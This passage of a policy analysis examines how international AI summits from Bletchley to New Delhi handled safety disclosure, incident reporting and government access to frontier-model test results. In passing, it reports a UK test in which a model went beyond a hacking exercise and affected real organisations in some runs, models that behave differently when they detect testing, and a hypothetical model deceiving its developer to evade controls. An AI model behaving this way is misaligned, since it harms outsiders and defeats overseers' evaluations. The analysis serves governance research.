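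Ajeya Cotra, who works on such investigations at METR, had warned against this in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, not just a verdict. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, which they find legally and socially awkward to discuss in private. Scientists who don't profit from faster development could join the debate about standards. Everyone could also judge the evaluators, so a company would gain less from hiring a friendly one.

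She accepts that companies will need some redactions. But she thinks the science is too young for anyone to "verify" that a model is safe, because companies do not yet make claims precise enough to check. If she is right, a government would learn very little from a certificate of safety alone, and the right to see one would not be worth much negotiation. Governments without frontier developers should ask for the evidence, or at least a list of what companies are withholding.

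### What Brazil or Canada can learn about a new model

Suppose an American company with over $500 million in revenue releases a model in February 2027. Training took 2 × 10^26 operations, so all four laws apply. The company has also signed the EU's code. Officials in Brasília and Ottawa want to know how dangerous the model is.

| Question | What Brazil and Canada can read | Who receives more |
|---|---|---|
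| How does the company manage severe risks? | Its published framework, with redactions | The EU's AI Office gets the full framework |
| What did it find before release? | A summary of its risk assessment | The AI Office gets a fuller report on the model; South Korea gets results too |
| How risky is the company's own use of its unreleased models? | Only what the company chooses to publish | California gets regular summaries |
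| Has anything gone badly wrong? | An anonymised yearly overview from California | California, New York and the EU get reports on individual incidents within days |
| What did government testers find? | Whatever the testers publish | Washington and London get their own results, if the company allowed the tests |

The first two rows show a real improvement on 2024. Both governments can read the company's framework and risk summary on its website, and California can fine the company if it publishes false statements about catastrophic risk. Both governments benefit from this California law, though they had no part in making it. They might also find the company's answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire, but these would cover its general practices and probably not the new model.

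Foreign governments are much worse off on incidents. If a model deceives its developer and gets around its controls in March, California's Office of Emergency Services should know by April. Brazil and Canada would wait for the state's yearly overview, which combines incidents and leaves out names. The law allows California to pass reports to the federal government but doesn't provide for sharing them with foreign governments.

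The US government's own knowledge of new models depends on agreements with the companies. The American institute that is now CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. Its unpublished results, particularly on weapons and hacking, are probably what other governments would most like to have, but no law obliges CAISI to share them. The home government still decides what is safe and appropriate to pass on, as it did under the Bletchley arrangement.

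Canada is in a somewhat stronger position than Brazil. It has had an AI safety institute since November 2024 and, unlike Brazil, belongs to an international network in which such institutes compare methods and run joint tests. Either country can test the model once it is on sale, but the company's safeguards are normally switched on for public users, so the tests would not show what the model can do without them.

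Britain's experience shows what more access can reveal, both to Britain and to other countries. In 2026 its AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in which the model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its account on 4 August, and Anthropic published its own analysis in October. Both are free, so officials in other capitals, such as Brasília, could read them too.

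They had this information because the institute chose to publish it. SB 53 probably would not have produced a report on the same events, nine runs that disturbed strangers' computers, because it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls counts even if nobody is injured, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

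California may close that gap. On 18 November 2026 it published recommendations for wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state and independent testing at every stage of a model's development. They would also let the state order a dangerous model shut down, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Gillian Hadfield, who had commented on the Seoul pledge in 2024, was one of the four advisers. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two laws on organisations that verify AI systems and on the independence of AI auditors. The recommendations are not law, and even if they are enacted, the extra incident reports would presumably still go to the state government first.

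Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. Brazil and Canada could require these reports on their own, as a condition of selling AI to their citizens. South Korea, with about 52 million people, has already tried a version of this, and Brazil has four times as many people. But the Trump administration objects to foreign rules on American technology companies, as Vance made clear in Paris, and a country that depends on American chips and models may not want to start that dispute alone.

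### Geneva in June 2027

It is not yet clear whether safety disclosure will be on the agenda at the Geneva summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. Companies should arrive with the usage figures they promised in New Delhi, but the Seoul commitments have no further deadline and do not require companies to report on severe risks in Geneva.

Switzerland has some reason of its own to raise the subject. It is not a member of the EU, so its officials, like Brazil's, have no access to the reports that companies send to the AI Office. Geneva also hosted the UN's Global Dialogue on AI in July 2026, which included countries without frontier developers.

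A modest request would have the best chance of being accepted. The companies already write summaries of their internal risks for California, and they could agree to send these in confidence to any government that endorses the summit's text and can protect the documents. They could also attach to every public risk report a list of the subjects they have removed, as METR did in November. Neither step would need a treaty or a new institution, though companies would worry about leaks, and the US government might object to sending sensitive information to 90 governments. Switzerland would have to propose these steps well before June, because in both Paris and New Delhi officials finished the wording days before the leaders arrived.

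## Did the change of agenda cost anything in safety?

The change of agenda probably weakened safety efforts, mainly by reducing pressure on companies. The Seoul summit gave developers a deadline for publishing safety frameworks, and seven of them published one in the two weeks around that deadline. Paris and New Delhi set no further deadline on severe risks. The scientific reports and the testing network that grew out of the early summits continued.

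People who argue about this often disagree about what the summits were for. Some AI researchers, and at least one developer, think governments gave up the one forum where they jointly pressed companies on severe risks. The Indian organisers think they corrected an agenda that suited a few rich countries. Critics of the technology industry, such as the AI Now Institute in New York, think the later summits served companies and neglected the harm AI already does.

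### "A missed opportunity"

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, used this phrase about Paris in a company statement. He expected AI systems to resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted the next summit to concentrate on keeping democracies ahead, on security risks such as loss of control, and on economic disruption. He also asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans, which went beyond the voluntary Seoul pledge that Anthropic had signed.

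Yoshua Bengio wrote on X that world leaders needed to take AI's major risks much more seriously and that the summit had missed its chance. Stuart Russell called the draft statement's omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement.

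Other companies were much happier with the summit. Sundar Pichai of Google told the audience that the biggest risk could be missing out. Sam Altman of OpenAI noticed a "very different energy" than at Bletchley and Seoul, and his colleagues said that in private meetings government leaders cared more about building data centres than about safety (Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025)). If that is accurate, France's agenda matched what many of its guests wanted.

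The most specific complaint about Paris comes from RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, which points out that the programme had no session where companies would account for the frameworks they had promised in Seoul. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

Critics expected New Delhi to be slightly better than Paris. Transformer's reason was that the organisers had at least kept frontier safety "on the table", though as one subject among many. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the safety group AI Safety Connect, worried about dilution and joked that a good consultant would have told India to cut its seven working groups to one or two.

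Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission replied that the conversation had moved on since Bletchley, and that over two years "the worst has not come true". But the governments at Bletchley had worried mainly about models that companies had yet to build, and two years without a catastrophe are little evidence about the safety of those models.

Bengio was milder before New Delhi than he had been after Paris. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that he did not expect treaties, but that summits help countries coordinate informally. An expert on international governance wanted the summits to continue, whatever their agenda, so that governments would have somewhere to meet if something went badly wrong.

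### The case for a correction

Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. He defended the change of agenda in a June 2026 podcast, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026). He thinks it would have been a mistake to open with the risk of human extinction in countries where AI could greatly improve basic health care and schooling. He wants governments there to encourage the use of AI and work out safeguards as it spreads.

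There is good evidence that most governments share his priorities. Before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank building countries' own abilities first. Most other groups put safety first. India therefore judged other governments' priorities correctly, but it can't claim that the rest of the world had lost interest in safety.

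He is also right that the earlier discussion left people out. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, told Transformer that mainstream AI safety work had drawn too little on expertise from the Global South. She and her partners planned to launch a research network on AI safety in New Delhi. Ravindran mentions what seems to be the same network, but describes it as a network for "Trustworthy AI".

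Ravindran's working group wrote a cautious guidance note that lists the issues a national AI policy should address and leaves the answers to each country. He said almost none of the 22 countries that endorsed it would have supported anything prescriptive. The Trusted AI Commons, which had still not opened in June, did not attract enough money to develop its own tests, so for now it will collect tests developed by others.

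### What does "more than 60 per cent" count?

According to the notes to the podcast, more than 60 per cent of the summit's events and discussions focused on "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration". Ravindran's own words in the transcript are looser. He said "more than 60 percent, I would say", and his list of subjects began with access and included "related matters". He then mentioned debates about open-source AI.

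The figure is therefore an estimate of how much of the programme had some connection with using AI well. By this standard, a session on cheap computing power for African universities would count as much as one on biological weapons. Later in the interview, he said he counts job losses as a safety issue too. He gave no breakdown, so the figure doesn't show how often anyone discussed severe risks.

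About 250 people attended AI Safety Connect's two-day safety meeting during the New Delhi summit, while hundreds of thousands came to the main venue, which gives a rough sense of safety's share of the event. Axios reported that Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, had said of Paris that the right people were having the right conversations there, even if the official results showed no tangible progress. The same may have been true of New Delhi, but conversations at side events don't oblige companies to do anything.

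Ravindran's account of what happened after February is a better guide to whether India could safely put severe risks aside. By June, AI models had proved able to find flaws in software and exploit them in several steps without human help. He admitted that people had not expected this. He said that India had to rely on other countries' models to find and repair such flaws in its own systems, and that the most capable model was "under embargo for most people".

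Tanner and colleagues report similar worries among members of the American-led Pax Silica alliance. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models.

Access and safety had become parts of the same problem, because a government that wants the strongest models for its hospitals and power companies also has to care about the harm those models could do to them, and about who decides when a model is too dangerous to export. Ravindran thought India should take this up with other governments rather than with companies. India had hosted those governments four months earlier, and the declaration they endorsed does not mention risk.

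### Did the summits serve industry?

AI Now published its objections a month before New Delhi, in a paper that also criticises the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, argue that voluntary pledges create "the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. They think the early summits concentrated on a narrow set of future risks and covered labour, competition and children's safety online much less. They also ask whether campaigners should attend at all, since the most important fights are national or, in the case of data centres, local.

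They also doubt that a summit about access would help poorer countries much. In their view, governments in the Global South are competing to offer their populations to AI companies as customers and sources of data. They cite India's public payment system, which was supposed to reduce the power of big technology companies. Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe now dominate it.

Writing for Brookings, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) complain in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* that civil society groups were excluded from the summit's main discussions on the day the technology executives appeared. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, raised this on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day. Alanoca and Okolo think such exclusions let weak arguments pass, such as Altman's reply to concerns about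 AI's energy use that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human".

Campaigners had made similar complaints in Paris:

- Kak and Myers West, who run AI Now, thought that the race between countries was about to eclipse the summit's public-interest aims.
- ARTICLE 19's *AI Summit* accused governments of paying lip service to human rights while they announced investments and moved towards deregulation.
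- The Ada Lovelace Institute found nothing in the declaration for holding companies accountable for harm, according to UKTN (2025).
- Christy Hoffman of UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, warned that AI would probably displace many millions of workers within five years.

Not all of these critics wanted the Bletchley agenda back. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI called Paris a missed opportunity but welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats. Birhane, in *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, saw progress in the summit's wider range of people and subjects, but thought it had overlooked corporate power, state surveillance and military AI.

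The complaint about rights is well supported, since governments dropped human rights from the New Delhi declaration. In moving from future risks to present benefits, the summit could have spent more time on present harms, but it did not. People worried about biological weapons and people worried about automated welfare decisions both got less from it than they had from Paris.

It is less clear that companies caused the change. They also attended Bletchley and Seoul, and they made their firmest promises at Seoul. They had plenty of influence in New Delhi, but governments were not asking them for much. Ravindran's working group had no company members, yet it produced a voluntary text because its member governments wanted one. He also said that the organisers had kept the companies' own New Delhi commitments "lightweight", and that two companies, which he did not name, still declined to sign.

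### Had the old wording bound anyone?

The Bletchley Declaration was not binding, and the Paris statement did not include the thresholds for severe risk that ministers in Seoul had hoped for. Eight of the 20 companies that eventually joined the Seoul commitments have not published a framework. Even Anthropic's promise to pause had an escape clause, and Williams and Freund conclude that all of the company's commitments had been conditional in principle.

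So deleting the wording released nobody from a legal duty, but voluntary texts can influence later laws. Eleven other companies adopted frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, and Williams and Freund say that these served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Lawmakers could copy a practice that companies had already said was feasible. The New Delhi commitments may also help lawmakers write rules on usage statistics, but they contain nothing on severe risks for lawmakers to copy.

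Some critics also blamed the Paris wording for dividing governments. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford argues that the United States and Britain did not sign the statement because it focused on the wrong issues. He notes that Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign either. His explanation is unconvincing as an argument for more safety language, because the United States and Britain both endorsed the New Delhi text, which had none.

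The hosts were also following a wider trend. The G7 countries scaled back their concerns about AI safety in favour of messages about prosperity, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Even if France and India had pushed for stronger wording, the other governments might not have signed it.

### Did companies feel less pressure?

The best evidence that a summit could change what companies did is the timing of their safety frameworks. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* announced in November 2025 that the number of companies with such frameworks had more than doubled that year. According to publication dates that Zhu collected, all seven new frameworks came out between 3 and 17 February, around the time of the Paris summit.

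Some of the seven might have published in 2025 anyway, for instance because European rules were on the way, but probably not all in the same fortnight. The credit belongs to the organisers of the Seoul summit, who got companies to agree to a deadline, whereas neither France nor India set a new one.

Companies weakened many of their promises afterwards, but the summits alone do not explain this. Safety was still at the centre of the summits when Anthropic first loosened its promise to pause, and the company's explanation for its February 2026 changes does not mention any summit. Anthropic did complain that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that discussions about safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level" in the United States.

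The same explanation does show why a forum would have been useful. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act together. But it had trouble locating the thresholds, which left it with a weak case. A summit could have helped governments and companies agree on what evidence would be sufficient, which is roughly the task the ministers in Seoul had started.

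A stricter summit in Paris would probably not have kept Anthropic from revising its policy, because the company was worried about competitors and American politics. But it could have made the revisions more awkward, because developers would have had to explain themselves to the assembled governments, many of which had no other way to question them.

Governments can also meet AI companies elsewhere. At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, about a dozen technology executives had lunch with the leaders. Anthropic's Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called for an AI coalition led by the United States, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the Americans could lead it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Amodei suggested that the members cooperate on access to frontier models and on a chip trade that excludes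 China.

A few weeks later the UN's Global Dialogue brought together all 193 member states, but the United States took part only at working level. Some experts in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised found the Dialogue abstract. As things stand, it will meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

Neither meeting replaces what Bletchley offered. The G7 lunch included leaders and companies, but not China, and only a few of the countries that will use AI without building it. The UN includes every country but has little influence over the companies. New Delhi brought together the United States, China, the main American developers and dozens of poorer countries, a better mix than Bletchley's. Governments therefore still had their forum in 2026, but they no longer used it to press developers on severe risks.

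### Did governments lose information?

On the whole, governments knew more about severe risks in 2026 than in 2023, partly because of work the early summits had started. The countries at Bletchley had asked for a scientific report on AI safety, which Britain commissioned and staffed. Bengio presented the 298-page first edition at a Paris university shortly before the 2025 summit (Hürriyet Daily News' *International report warns against loss of control over AI*). Transformer complained that the summit's organisers had pushed the report "into a back room".

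Despite the change of agenda, the International AI Safety Report team published two updates in late 2025 and a second full report in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to the advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

The second report is more worrying than the first. AI systems now match or beat experts on some tests relevant to biological weapons, such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures for viruses. Some models also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, so a good result in a test before release is less reassuring than it used to be. Governments had these findings when they met in New Delhi, but their declaration didn't use any of them.

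Bengio confirmed that the United States, which had backed the first report, declined to back the second. The US had commented on drafts, and it is unclear whether it disliked the contents or was simply withdrawing from another international project. The loss of US backing is mostly symbolic for the science but matters more politically, because most frontier developers are American.

The report is also limited by design, because Bengio and the advisory panel do not endorse any policy and cannot make a company hand over its test results. The same is true of the UN's new scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, in July 2026, the panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Governments had used the Paris statement to renew their promise to set up that panel, so the summit did something for scientific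 advice even though it neglected the existing report.

The government institutes that test AI models also kept working together. Ten members set up an international network in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

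The institutes continued their work under the new name. In one joint exercise, they tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists nine of the ten members as participants, all except the United States. Developers promised similar testing in New Delhi a year later, but did not single out safety.

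By February 2026 the members had agreed on eight principles for good testing, including that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test (UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). They had not settled how much to reveal about dangerous capabilities. In July they met in Seoul and completed their first guide for outside evaluators, which covers practical matters such as choosing benchmarks, keeping logs and getting a model's best performance (UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). Canada's institute argued there for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards.

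This is useful technical work, and a declaration about "impact" did it no obvious harm. But a shared method doesn't give Kenya's institute access to unreleased American models. India, which hosted the fourth summit, is not a member of the main surviving project on testing, and neither are Brazil and China.

The experts whose discussion Tanner and colleagues summarised shared this concern about what happens inside companies. They could see little of how developers manage risks beyond what model cards and published frameworks contain. One was alarmed by a recent breach of internal data at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during OpenAI's tests of unreleased models. The group suggested deciding which information companies should publish and which they should give only to institutions and evaluators.

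The US government has meanwhile sought more access for itself. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers let federal officials use certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. At Bletchley, companies had agreed to let Britain's institute test models before release. Most other governments had never had such access, so they did not lose it when the agenda changed. They could have asked for it in New Delhi, but instead they asked the same companies for statistics on jobs and skills.
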